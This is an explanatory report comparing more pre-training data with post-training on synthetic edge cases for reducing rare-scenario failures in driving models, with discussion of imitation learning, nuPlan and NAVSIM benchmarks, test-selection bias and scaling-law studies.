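# More pre-training data or post-training on synthetic edge cases: which better reduces rare-scenario failures in driving models?

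## What are the two ways to reduce a driving model's failures in rare scenarios?

A driving model is a neural network that uses information about the road and traffic to plan its vehicle's path. Developers train most such models on recordings of human driving, and the models perform well in ordinary traffic. They fail more often in rare, safety-critical scenarios, such as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. Developers have two main ways to reduce these failures. The first is to train on more recordings, which requires larger fleets and longer collection campaigns. The second is to train an existing model further on artificial variants of the scenes in which it fails. This requires computation, and the artificial scenes may differ from real ones in important ways.

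### What goes into a driving model and what comes out

Some driving models start from camera images. The model in *World Engine* (2026), a study that compares the two remedies directly, uses images from eight cameras to pick a path for the next few seconds from a fixed list of candidates. Other models start from a map with tracked objects, after separate software has turned the sensor data into boxes with positions and speeds. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of this type from Waymo, the robotaxi company. It takes in the surrounding vehicles, points along the road, the traffic lights and the route, and outputs steering and acceleration. The vehicle that a driving model controls is called the ego vehicle.

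How hard it is to make an artificial scene depends on the model's input. For a map-based model, engineers only have to move a box that represents another car. For a camera-based model, software has to render what all eight cameras would have recorded from a place where the car never was. A camera-based model can also fail to recognise the other car at all, and moving boxes won't expose that failure.

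### Learning from a cut-in

Imitation learning treats what the human driver did as the right answer. In a recording of a cut-in, for example, a car from the next lane merges closely in front, and the driver eases off the accelerator until the gap opens again. The model receives the situation *s* and assigns a probability π(*a*|*s*) to each possible action *a*. Training then adjusts the network to raise the average of log π(*a*|*s*) over the actions that humans took, so easing off becomes more probable in similar situations.

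Pre-training is the first, large run of imitation training. It uses the whole collection of recordings and produces the base model. Post-training is any later, smaller run that adjusts the base model. It is called supervised fine-tuning when it continues the imitation training on selected examples, such as a few thousand cut-ins.

In reinforcement learning, the model drives through the cut-in many times in simulation, a formula called the reward scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. In a guide to its training software, NVIDIA suggests a simple reward that adds the progress made and subtracts 10 for a collision, 5 for leaving the road, and a little for distance from the recorded path. If progress runs from 0 to 1 and we ignore the distance penalty, an attempt in which the car brakes and covers 0.6 of the route scores 0.6. If the car instead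 holds its speed, covers 0.9 of the route and clips the merging car, the attempt scores −9.1.

Imitation has no explicit penalty for collisions. A path that clips another car's bumper may be only centimetres from the path the human drove, so the imitation objective hardly penalises it. Lu and colleagues suspect this is why their imitation models had so many small side collisions. Training on reward alone is also difficult, because people have to write the reward formula and much of good driving is hard to write down. When Lu and colleagues trained a model this way, it swerved more, accelerated abruptly and covered only 78% of the distance the human drivers did. It also failed more often than the imitation model over the full range of traffic (6.66% of test segments against 4.35%). Many developers therefore combine imitation and reward.

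### Why imitation is weak in danger

In a Waymo study, Lu and colleagues trained driving models on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They counted a failure whenever the ego vehicle hit something or left the road. Plain imitation failed in 4.35% of all test segments but in 9.74% of the hardest 1%. A classifier ranked segments by difficulty, based on how likely a collision or near miss was when Waymo's own planning software drove them again in simulation.

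One cause is the shortage of examples, which Liu and Feng (2024) describe mathematically in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a commentary in *Nature Communications*. Training uses random batches of examples. For each batch, the procedure averages a gradient, the direction in which to adjust every parameter of the network. An event's rarity *r* is −log₁₀ of its probability, so a one-in-a-million event has *r* = 6. If ordinary moments contribute nothing to the gradient on average, because they contain no information about danger, an average over all moments still points the right way in the long run. But its variance is at least 10^*r* times that of an average that keeps the contributions of the rare moments and sets all others to zero, or at least a million times for the one-in-a-million event.

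The theorem needs two conditions, which fit different stages of training. One is that ordinary moments contribute nothing on average, which is plausible once a model has mastered ordinary driving. The other is that gradients are about as large on rare moments as on common ones, which Liu and Feng expect mainly at the start of training. A trained model makes bigger errors in dangerous moments, so its gradients are larger there. If the squared gradient on rare moments is a hundred times the average, the guaranteed factor drops from a million to ten thousand, which is still a lot of noise. Liu and Feng also say that neither condition has to hold strictly in practice.

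They add two observations that do not depend on the theorem. In perception tasks, common cases often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual rebalancing techniques handle ratios below about a thousand to one. Also, every improvement in safety makes the remaining failures rarer, which leaves fewer examples for the next round of training. They propose collecting or generating more rare events to train on, developing models that generalise better from little data, and reducing how often cars get into dangerous situations, for instance by using roadside sensors.

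The second cause is compounding error. Suppose the model reacts to the cut-in a quarter of a second late. It is now closer to the merging car than any driver in the recordings was, so its next action is less reliable, and a mistake takes it further from its training data. Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) call this covariate shift. A model can therefore match recorded human actions closely and still drive badly. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a report on experiments in an open driving simulator, calls low error on held-out recordings "necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability".

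*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a classic bound that Ross and Bagnell proved in an earlier paper. If a model errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visited, its expected number of mistakes over *T* steps of its own driving can be as high as *T*²ε, because one early error may cause mistakes at every later step. At ten decisions a second, a 20-second drive has 200 steps. With ε = 0.001, the model would make 0.2 mistakes on average if its errors were independent, but could make up to 40 in the worst case.

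Researchers still dispute how often the worst case applies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that imitation with the logarithmic objective given above can reduce the growth from quadratic to linear. Their proof assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly, and the improvement holds in general only for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, which human drivers do not. For continuous actions such as steering and braking, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) reports that the error of simple imitating policies grows exponentially with the length of the drive, even in some quite benign control problems.

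More recordings still help, because they lower the error rate on recorded situations, which each of these results multiplies. But the theory suggests that examples from situations the model itself gets into help more than another hour of the same human driving. Ross and colleagues built a method called DAgger on this idea. The model drives, an expert supplies the right action for every situation it reached, those answers are added to the training set, and the cycle repeats. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to the length of the drive, provided the expert could recover from the model's errors within a few steps. Nobody can recover half a second before impact, so the guarantee is weakest in the rare scenarios this report is about. Developers also cannot gather the examples by letting a half-trained car get into cut-ins on a public road, which is a large part of the case for simulation.

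### The two routes, and the four choices that separate them

The first way is to add pre-training data, training the same network with the same imitation objective on more recordings. Rare scenarios appear at their natural rate, so ten times as many recordings contain roughly ten times as many cut-ins, along with ten times as much uneventful cruising. Researchers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to how error falls as data grows, to describe the improvement.

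The second way is to post-train a finished base model on synthetic edge cases. Developers look for recorded scenes that the model handles badly, generate variants of them by computer, and train the model further on these variants, usually with a reward. They usually mix in some ordinary recordings so that the model does not get worse at everyday driving.

The two routes differ in four ways, so comparing them directly changes four things at once. The last column of the table lists how a developer could instead start from the first route and change only one thing.

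| Choice | More pre-training data | Post-training on synthetic edge cases | Changing this choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which scenes | Whatever the fleet recorded | Scenes where the base model fails | Pre-train on recordings rich in real rare scenarios |
| Where they come from | The road | Computer-made variants of recorded scenes | Mix synthetic scenes into pre-training |
| Training signal | Imitation | Usually reward | Add a reward to the main run, on recorded scenes |
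| When | In the main run | After it | Fine-tune the base model on further ordinary recordings |

Separating these choices matters because some of them cost little. Liu and Feng's theorem supports training on selected rare scenes but does not address whether those scenes should be real or synthetic. The practical reason to use synthetic scenes is that the supply of real ones runs out.

Lu and colleagues varied two of the four choices, scene selection and training signal, and started every scene from a real recording. On the hardest 1% of segments, a model trained to imitate the full collection of 6.4 million segments failed 9.74% of the time. A model trained to imitate only the hardest tenth failed 5.79% of the time, although its training set held just 400,000 segments. Adding a reward for keeping clear of other vehicles and the road edge lowered the failure rate to 3.72% with the full collection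 and 2.59% with the hardest tenth. Together, the two changes cut failures by almost three quarters, using no synthetic traffic scenes and applying the reward from the start of the main training run.

The model with the fewest failures covered 88% of the human drivers' distance, compared with 99% for plain imitation, so it may fail less partly because it drives more cautiously. The other cars in the simulation replayed their recorded motion and could not respond to the ego vehicle. Imitation of only the hardest 1% of segments, about 40,000, raised failures across all traffic from 4.35% to 6.85%, so selection can also be too narrow. The reward doesn't account for all of the improvement from reinforcement learning, which also gives the model practice in situations its own driving creates. A method that imitates humans while driving in simulation, with no reward for safety, reduced failures on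 the hardest 1% to 7.28% when trained on the full collection.

Several options therefore lie between the two routes. A company can search its fleet's recordings for real rare scenes. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's "shadow mode", which compares the software's driving with the human's to pick out events of interest, though they found no published details. The company can then fine-tune the model on such scenes, by imitation or by reinforcement learning. It can also generate synthetic scenes early and include them in the main training run, which leaves no separate post-training stage. If one of these options worked as well as the full second route, that ingredient would explain the benefit, and the rest of the route would be hard to justify.

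A fair comparison would give both routes the same network, starting recordings, and budget for computing and data collection. It would test them on the same rare scenarios, all excluded from both routes' training. It would also change the four choices one at a time, so that a gain from selecting hard scenes or adding a reward would not be mistaken for a gain from synthetic data.

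## How are rare-scenario failures measured on nuPlan and related benchmarks?

*World Engine* compares more pre-training data with post-training on synthetic edge cases, using a test made from nuPlan, a public collection of driving recordings with its own simulator. Researchers have made several other tests from the same recordings, so "tested on nuPlan" can refer to tests that differ in what the model sees, how long it drives, how the surrounding traffic behaves and how the score is calculated.

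### The recordings and nuPlan's own tests

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) describes nuPlan as 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Software labelled the road users and traffic lights and sorted moments of driving into 73 scenario types. The full camera and lidar recordings take up more than 200 terabytes, so the team released them for only 128 hours, a tenth of the total. Camera-based models therefore have far less of nuPlan to learn from than map-based ones. The dataset also contains few dangerous situations by design. The team told its drivers to drive safely and excluded night driving and heavy rain, which would have degraded the automatic labels.

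nuPlan's open-loop test compares the model's planned path with the path the human drove, and the plan changes nothing that happens next. In its closed-loop tests, the ego vehicle follows the model's plan and the scene continues from wherever the vehicle ends up. An episode lasts 15 seconds, with ten simulation steps a second, according to *CarPlanner* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on nuPlan. The other cars either replay their recorded motion or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists always replay their recorded motion, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model.

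Both replayed and IDM traffic distort the test. A replayed car cannot react, so it may drive into the back of an ego vehicle that slows down more than the human driver did. An IDM car brakes but keeps to the centre line of its lane, so a dangerous cut-in from the recording may disappear when IDM controls the traffic.

The closed-loop score is a weighted average of safety margin, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort. It is halved or reduced to zero if the ego vehicle has an at-fault collision, leaves the drivable area, enters oncoming lanes or fails to make some progress.

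Researchers usually test on a subset of nuPlan. A common one is Test14-Random, which has 261 scenes. *CarPlanner* reports a score of about 90 out of 100 on it for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that simulates several candidate paths and picks the best. With scores that high, an ordinary subset is a poor measure of rare failures, so researchers have built harder tests. For each of 14 scenario types, Test14-hard keeps the scenes where PDM-Closed did worst. interPlan alters recorded scenes to add situations that nuPlan lacks, such as construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. Both run in nuPlan's simulator, which cannot render camera images, so they can only test models that take a map and tracked objects as input.

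### NAVSIM and the PDM Score

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test for camera-based models that requires no rendering. The model receives real images from the start of a scene and plans a path for the next four seconds. Software then moves the ego vehicle along that path while all other road users repeat their recorded motion. The model receives no further images during those four seconds, so the test is open-loop, but it scores what would happen on the planned path instead of the path's distance from the human driver's.

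The result is the PDM Score (PDMS), named after the family of planners that PDM-Closed belongs to:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

The score runs from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply it by 100. *World Engine* gives the following definitions for its open-loop tests.

| Term | What it measures | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| NC (no at-fault collision) | Whether the ego vehicle causes a collision, for instance by hitting something with its front | 1 for none, 0.5 for one collision with a static object, 0 for a collision with a moving road user |
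| DAC (drivable area compliance) | Whether every corner of the vehicle stays on the drivable area | 1 or 0 |
| TTC (time to collision) | Whether the vehicle always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision, assuming it holds its speed and heading | 1 or 0 |
| EP (ego progress) | Distance covered along the route, divided by the distance PDM-Closed finds it could safely cover | 0 to 1 |
| C (comfort) | Whether acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within limits | 1 or 0 |

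Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a junction cautiously. It hits nothing, stays on the road, keeps a safe margin and brakes gently, but covers only 48% of the distance PDM-Closed could have. Its score is (5 + 5 × 0.48 + 2) / 12, or 0.78. If it hits a moving cyclist, NC is 0, which makes the whole score 0. If it hits a traffic cone instead, the score halves to 0.39.

A car that never moves gets a PDMS of 7/12, or 0.58, provided no other road user comes dangerously close. In nuPlan's own closed-loop test, the same car would score zero because that test requires some progress. An average PDMS of 0.58 could therefore come from a model that never moves, or from one that drives perfectly in 58% of scenes and crashes in the rest. Measuring failures requires the collision and off-road figures as well as the average.

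### What the filter removes

Most recorded driving consists of waiting or going straight. *NAVSIM* reports that on the unfiltered recordings, a rule that holds the current speed and heading scores 79 out of 100, compared with 91 for the human drivers. NAVSIM therefore drops every scene in which this rule scores above 80. It also drops scenes in which the human driver scores below 80, to remove faulty labels and ensure that an acceptable path exists. On the remaining scenes, the rule scores 22 and the humans score 95. These scenes are split into navtrain, with 103,288 for training, and navtest, with 12,146 for testing.

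The filter removes easy scenes, but its condition on the human driver also removes dangerous ones. If the human had a near miss, TTC is 0 and the score cannot exceed 7/12, or 58 out of 100, so the filter removes the scene. If the human braked hard enough to break the comfort limits, C is 0, and the filter keeps the scene only if the human covered at least 92% of PDM-Closed's distance, which is unlikely in an emergency stop.

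Published results fit this arithmetic. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which presents a post-training method called R2SE, reports that the human drivers on navtest score 100 for time to collision and 99.9 for comfort. The remaining scenes are harder than average mainly because the driver turns or changes speed. A model can still fail in them, but they contain no near misses by the human driver and hardly any emergency braking.

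*World Engine* may understate the benefit of more real driving data in rare scenarios. The extra pre-training scenes in its experiment come from navtrain, so they include no examples of a human driver getting through a near miss. Unfiltered fleet recordings would contain at least a few.

### Where navtest scores stand in 2026

Recent models score close to the human drivers on navtest. R2SE reached 91.6 in 2025, and *RefineDrive* (2026), another post-training method, reports 91.7. The human drivers score 94.8. They lose points almost entirely on progress, because PDM-Closed's estimate of the safe distance is often longer than the distance they drove. PDM-Closed itself scores 89.1, even though it receives the exact positions of all objects, which the camera-based models have to find in the images.

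Because top scores are already close to the maximum, researchers have extended the benchmark. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses NAVSIM's second version, whose score, EPDMS, also covers traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and an additional comfort check. On navtest, RefineDrive's model scores 89.4 under EPDMS, 2.3 points lower than the same model scores on the same scenes under the original scoring.

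The second version also includes navhard, a set of difficult scenes with two stages. The model first plans from real images, as in navtest. It then plans again from images rendered at positions the vehicle could have reached by then. This tests, without a full simulation, whether a model can recover from a slightly wrong position. The test is still not closed-loop, because these images are rendered before the model makes its first plan.

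### World Engine's 288 scenes

*World Engine* uses a different hard subset of 288 navtest scenes, or 2.4% of the total, in which driving models are likely to crash or leave the road. They include intersections, stop signs, ordinary lane following and encounters with several vehicles at once. Because the subset is so small, improving from 0 to 80 points on all 288 scenes would raise a model's overall navtest score by only 1.9 points.

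The open-loop version works like NAVSIM: the model plans once from real images, and the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. For the closed-loop version, the team rebuilt each scene with 3D Gaussian Splatting, which represents it as many small coloured blobs so that software can render it from new viewpoints. The model receives rendered images from its eight cameras and plans a path. The vehicle follows the path for half a second, the simulator renders what the cameras would now see, and the model plans again. An episode lasts four seconds, so the model plans eight times. The other traffic follows IDM.

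*World Engine* reports the success rate as its main result. This is the share of episodes in which the ego vehicle neither causes a collision nor leaves the drivable area. The paper also reports a closed-loop PDMS, which applies the PDMS formula to the path the vehicle drove among traffic that reacted to it. This version measures progress against the distance the human drove rather than PDM-Closed's estimate.

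The closed-loop test captures compounding errors, which is a big advantage over NAVSIM, but it is narrow. A vehicle that stops in its lane for no reason succeeds if nothing happens within four seconds, so the success rate needs to be reported with a progress figure. IDM traffic is also milder than the traffic in World Engine's post-training, where a generative model steers other cars into the ego vehicle's path. The rendered images get worse as the vehicle moves away from the recorded route, so poor images may cause some of the failures.

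The number of scenes also limits precision, because each scene accounts for 0.35 percentage points of the success rate. The scenes may not all be independent. NAVSIM's recordings supply two possible starting points per second, and scenes that start close together can show the same event, so three or four failures could have a single cause.

### Whose failures selected the scenes?

Results on a test built from failures depend on which model's failures were used to choose the scenes. *World Engine* describes the 288 scenes only as those where "baseline models are most likely to fail". OpenDriveLab (2026), the research group that published the data, lists them as "navtest_failures" and does not identify a model either. One set of training scenes in the same release is named after Hydra-MDP, a separate driving model, so the team did collect failures from more than one source.

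The published scores suggest that the 288 scenes in the open-loop test were probably not chosen because the base model failed them in open-loop testing. That model, which was trained on half of navtrain before post-training, averages 47 out of 100 on these scenes. If they had been chosen for its failures, nearly every scene would score 0, or at most 50 if the car hit a static object. An average of 47 would then require almost every failure to be a collision with a static object during an otherwise excellent drive, which is unlikely.

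The number of scenes suggests the same conclusion. When the team ran the base model on the model's own training half, it found problems in 5,340 scenes, about a tenth of the total. At a similar rate, the model would have trouble in more than a thousand navtest scenes, but only 288 were selected. The selection most likely used another model, or only scenes in which several models failed.

A test built from one model's failures is biased against that model, because failure is partly luck. If two equally good models each fail in 290 navtest scenes, with 145 failures in common, a test made from the first model's failures would give the first model a success rate of 0% and the second a rate of 50%. If developers then retrained the first model on the same data in a different order, some of those failures would disappear and others would appear in scenes outside the test. Its score would rise through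 regression to the mean, although its driving had not improved.

The direction of the bias in *World Engine* depends on which model was used to select the rare scenes. If the base model's failures helped determine the selection, post-training would look better than it is. If the team used a model trained on all of navtrain, that model would score too low on the rare scenes, which would also favour post-training by making extra pre-training data look less useful than it is. Using an unrelated model would affect the two approaches more evenly, so the comparison between them would be more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

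Researchers can avoid the problem by selecting scenes without using any of the models being compared. *WOD-E2E* (2026), which describes a Waymo dataset of challenging driving, sorts its scenes into 11 groups by content, including construction, cyclists and cut-ins. Such a test covers recognisable situations, though many of its scenes may be easy for a good model. For the 288 scenes, a simple check would be to retrain the base model from a different random starting point and see how much its score changes.

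### Collisions that open-loop scores miss

An open-loop test checks one plan from a situation that a human driver created, so errors cannot compound. *BLUE* (2026), a study of driving models that also process language, notes that NAVSIM leaves out compounding errors. *DriveArena* (2025), which presents a closed-loop simulator, notes that a model can do well in open-loop tests on simple recordings just by continuing to drive as before.

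*NAVSIM* offers some evidence that PDMS reduces the problem. For a range of planners run in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator, on 396 scenes chosen with the same filter, PDMS matched the closed-loop results better than distance from the human path did. But the simulator has no camera images, so those planners received maps and exact object positions. The experiment therefore could not test what happens when a camera-based model drifts off course and its view changes.

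NVIDIA's results for Alpamayo 2 Super, a recent driving model with 34 billion parameters, illustrate the gap between open-loop and closed-loop testing. In open-loop tests on 1,434 difficult recorded samples, NVIDIA reports an average error of 0.911 metres over 6.4 seconds. This figure uses the best of six predicted paths, but a car can follow only one. NVIDIA also ran the model in AlpaSim, its closed-loop simulator, which repeatedly renders camera images and applies the model's chosen action. On 913 reconstructed scenes, the model scored 1.50 ± 0.13 on AlpaSim's own scale. According to a summary on NVIDIA's page that the company labels as AI-generated, these runs revealed collisions and close encounters that did not show up in the open-loop figures.

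As in imitation training, a path close to the human driver's can still lead to a collision. NVIDIA used a different open-loop measure and different scenes, so its results do not show how many collisions PDMS would miss. *World Engine* provides more direct evidence on this. One of its post-trained models gained 12 points of open-loop PDMS on the rare scenes, but its closed-loop success rate stayed flat.

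NeuroNCAP, another closed-loop test, directly measures how driving models react to imminent collisions. It takes its name and approach from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. The simulator rebuilds scenes from nuScenes, an older public dataset, and places a stationary, oncoming or side-crossing vehicle in the ego vehicle's way. A model gets full marks for avoiding the collision and partial marks for reducing the speed of impact. AlpaSim covers a wider range of recorded driving. Neither test uses nuPlan's recordings for its scenes.

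### Why "nuPlan-based" scores are not interchangeable

The table compares four tests that use nuPlan recordings.

| Test | Scenes | What the model receives | How it drives | Other traffic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test14-Random | 261 | Map and tracked objects | Replans for 15 seconds | Replayed or IDM | nuPlan closed-loop score |
| navtest | 12,146 | Real sensor data | One four-second plan | Replayed | PDMS, or EPDMS in version 2 |
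| *World Engine*, rare open-loop | 288 | Real camera images | One four-second plan | Replayed | PDMS |
| *World Engine*, rare closed-loop | 288 | Rendered camera images | Eight plans in four seconds | IDM | Success rate and closed-loop PDMS |

PDM-Closed scores about 90 on both Test14-Random and navtest, but the match is a coincidence. The Test14-Random score covers 15 seconds of repeated planning, while the navtest score covers a single four-second plan in scenes that NAVSIM filtered for difficulty.

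PDMS scores from different tests can be on different scales. *World Engine*'s base model has a PDMS of 86 on common scenes, 47 on rare scenes in open loop and 61 on rare scenes in closed loop. The two rare-scene scores are not directly comparable because, in the closed-loop test, the model can correct its plan every half second, other cars brake for it, and its progress is measured against a different reference distance.

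Comparing two models therefore requires running both on the same test. The research group KE:SAI did this in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which released a small driving model with its full training recipe. The group ran one set of weights on six benchmarks and compared it with other models separately on each, using that benchmark's own metric. In AlpaSim, its 68-million-parameter model outperformed NVIDIA's earlier Alpamayo 1 and 1.5.

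## What does more pre-training data do for rare scenarios?

More recordings lower a driving model's average error, and several companies have measured how fast the error falls. Researchers know much less about the effect on rare scenarios, because most of these measurements average over all kinds of traffic.

### How a scaling law works

To find a scaling law, researchers train the same network several times on different amounts of data and fit a curve to the results. A common form is

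error = floor + A × D^(−b)

where D is the amount of data, and A and b are constants that come out of the fit. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Part of it comes from the task, since two careful drivers may take slightly different paths through the same scene. Part may come from the network, which can be too small or receive too little information.

Suppose the floor is 0.5 metres, and a model trained on 10,000 hours of driving has an average error of 0.9 metres. More data can only reduce the 0.4 metres above the floor. Under this formula, each halving of that excess takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is about 10 times at b = 0.3 and 32 times at b = 0.2. At b = 0.3, the developer would need 100,000 hours to reach 0.7 metres and a million hours to reach 0.6.

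### How many rare events a collection contains

In the formula, D counts all driving, eventful or not. Suppose a particular dangerous event happens once in 2,000 hours. A collection of 80,000 hours would contain about 40 examples. The 128 hours of nuPlan that include camera recordings would contain 0.064 on average, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−0.064), or 6%. A developer needs about 6,000 hours for a 95% chance of at least one example. Even then, millions of uneventful moments dilute that example's effect on training, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity.

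Rarity could also make extra data more valuable. When a collection grows from 8,000 to 80,000 hours, an event that occurs about once every 2,000 hours goes from about 4 examples to 40, and the model may learn a lot from the extra 36. Ordinary lane keeping already has an enormous number of examples at 8,000 hours, so its error may be close to its minimum. Error on a rare scenario could therefore still be falling quickly after the average error has leveled off. Checking this requires separate scores for different kinds of driving.

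### Returns by manoeuvre

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this. It reports on a camera-based model at NVIDIA, trained by imitation on ten nested datasets that double in size from 16 to 8,192 hours. The recordings came from more than ten countries, and the training and test drives took place in separate areas. The main measure was the distance between the ego vehicle's predicted and actual positions after three seconds. The table gives the results for the smaller of two networks and the amount of data the larger network needed to match them.

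| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Error at 8,192 hours | Reduction from the last doubling | Hours the larger network needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.880 m | 2.5% | 2,970 |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.731 m | 3.5% | 2,597 |
| Lane changing | 3.0% | 1.543 m | 2.5% | 1,815 |

The fitted exponent b is 0.41 for lane keeping and 0.35 for lane changing. According to these fits, increasing the data from 16 to 8,192 hours lowered the error by 42% in lane keeping and 30% in lane changing, the least common manoeuvre. Turning is almost as uncommon, but its error fell by 41%, following a slightly different formula that also levels off. So less common manoeuvres did not consistently gain more or less from extra data.

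Lane keeping accounts for most of the average error. If the test drives have the same mix as the data overall, lane changes contribute only about 5% of the total error, and halving the lane-change error would lower the average by less than 3%. A dangerous event that happens once in 2,000 hours would not noticeably affect the average. A developer who watches only the overall curve might not be able to tell whether performance in rare scenarios has improved a lot or not at all.

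The overall curve suggests that more data would lower the average error only modestly. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a further 1% reduction would take about 4,000 more hours of recordings, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. These numbers rise steeply because the fitted curve levels off about 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, and even unlimited recordings would not lower it further.

But the floor is specific to the smaller network, which has 18.4 million parameters. A network with 31.5 million parameters reached the same average error with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than the smaller one needed. The saving was largest for lane changes, at 78%. The smaller network's limited capacity therefore explains part of what looked like a shortage of useful data, and it had the most effect on lane changes, the rarest manoeuvre.

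Floors are also hard to estimate. In the supplement to *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the curve fitted to the five smallest datasets has no floor and an exponent of 0.13. Adding just the 512-hour run produces a floor of 0.79 metres and an exponent of 0.33. Forecasts built on such fits tend to be too optimistic. Using runs of up to 2,048 hours, the team predicted that the model would need 4,793 hours of data to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

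None of these manoeuvres counts as a rare scenario in this report. The team explains in the supplement that it did not analyse corner cases because doing so would have required subjective definitions, targeted labelling and extra software to detect them.

The closed-loop results were worse. Naumann and colleagues tested the models on two highway routes with little traffic in NVIDIA's DRIVE Sim simulator, measuring how far they drove before leaving the drivable area. The distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre. Neither more varied training images nor larger planning layers helped. The team attributes the plateau partly to compounding errors. The gap between real and simulated images may also have contributed. A model that leaves an almost empty highway every kilometre has a basic problem staying in its lane, so this plateau is weak evidence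 about rare scenarios.

### Waymo's evidence for scale

The strongest case for more data comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers, about 55 times as much as Naumann and colleagues had. At its natural frequency, an event that happens once in 2,000 hours would appear more than 200 times in that much driving. Waymo also filtered the recordings for interesting and varied situations, including construction zones, emergency vehicles and negotiations with pedestrians over who goes first.

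The models predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. They are map-based, so the study does not show how much a camera-based model would improve at recognising something unusual if it were trained on more data.

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, and looked for the best balance between model size and number of training examples at each of seven computing budgets. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63, where C is the computing budget, and the best number of examples grew in proportion to C^0.44. With ten times the budget, the best model would therefore be 4.3 times as large and trained on 2.8 times as many examples.

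At the same budget, the best driving model was also about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves more of the budget for examples. The team suspects that this is partly because most recordings show uneventful driving, so a model needs a great many of them to learn the less common behaviours. If that is right, a large collection matters because it contains more examples of those behaviours.

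For the closed-loop test, the team briefly fine-tuned each model to follow a route and had it drive for 30 seconds, making ten decisions a second. Some of the other road users replayed their recorded motion, and others were controlled by learned models and could react. The test scenes came from a separate set that the team had searched for interesting and diverse situations. A run counted as a failure if the ego vehicle caused a collision or progressed significantly more or less than the human driver.

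The number of failures fell steadily as the computing power used for training grew, roughly following a power law plus a constant, like the formula above but with computing power in place of data. The team adjusted how strongly each model favoured progress until all were about equally assertive, so no model could do better by driving timidly, as the safest model in Lu and colleagues' experiments may have done.

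This is much better evidence than a plateau on two highway routes, because the models share one architecture and training objective, the test is closed-loop, and the scenes are harder than average. It also answers a common objection to open-loop research, which is that a better open-loop score often did not mean better closed-loop driving in earlier studies. Those studies compared models that differed in design as well as quality. When Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale, both kinds of score improved.

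The evidence does not establish a scaling law for rare scenarios. The failure count includes driving too slowly or too fast as well as collisions, so dangerous failures might have fallen faster or more slowly than the total. The trend reflects larger models as well as more data. The budgets span a little more than a factor of 100, and the optimal number of training examples grows as the budget to the power 0.44, so a hundredfold larger budget calls for only about eight times as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues say they would need several more orders of magnitude to establish whether closed-loop failures follow a power law.

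Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a summary for general readers, goes further and concludes that more data and computing power can improve real-world performance. That is plausible, but the closed-loop results all come from simulation.

In a smaller experiment in the study, the team trained models only on the movements of road users other than Waymo's own vehicles, then tested how well the models predicted a Waymo vehicle's path. Ten miles of this observed driving improved predictions as much as two to three miles of driving by Waymo's own drivers. A fleet of careful drivers has few near misses of its own but records many mistakes by other people, and this result suggests that a model can learn about rare events from those mistakes too. All the observations came from Waymo's own sensors, though, so observed miles from other sources, such as traffic cameras,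 may be less useful.

### Adding the right recordings

A developer can also add real recordings of selected scenarios. Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (December 2024), using ONE-Drive, a collection of 4 million short driving demonstrations totaling about 30,000 hours. The team, which included researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, sorted the demonstrations into 23 scenario types and picked two that its model handled badly. Judging by their labels, one is a lane change on the way down to a side road and the other is a merge from a side road onto a main road or highway. The team then increased the number of these demonstrations while keeping the whole training set at 2 million.

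| Scenario type | Demonstrations in training | Average error (ADE) |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change towards a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Merge onto a main road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

Roughly quadrupling the examples lowered the error by a third for the lane change and by a quarter for the merge. This required fewer than 17,000 additional demonstrations of the lane change and fewer than 2,000 of the merge, each less than 1% of the training set. The error is the average distance from the human driver's path in an open-loop test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model also crashed less.

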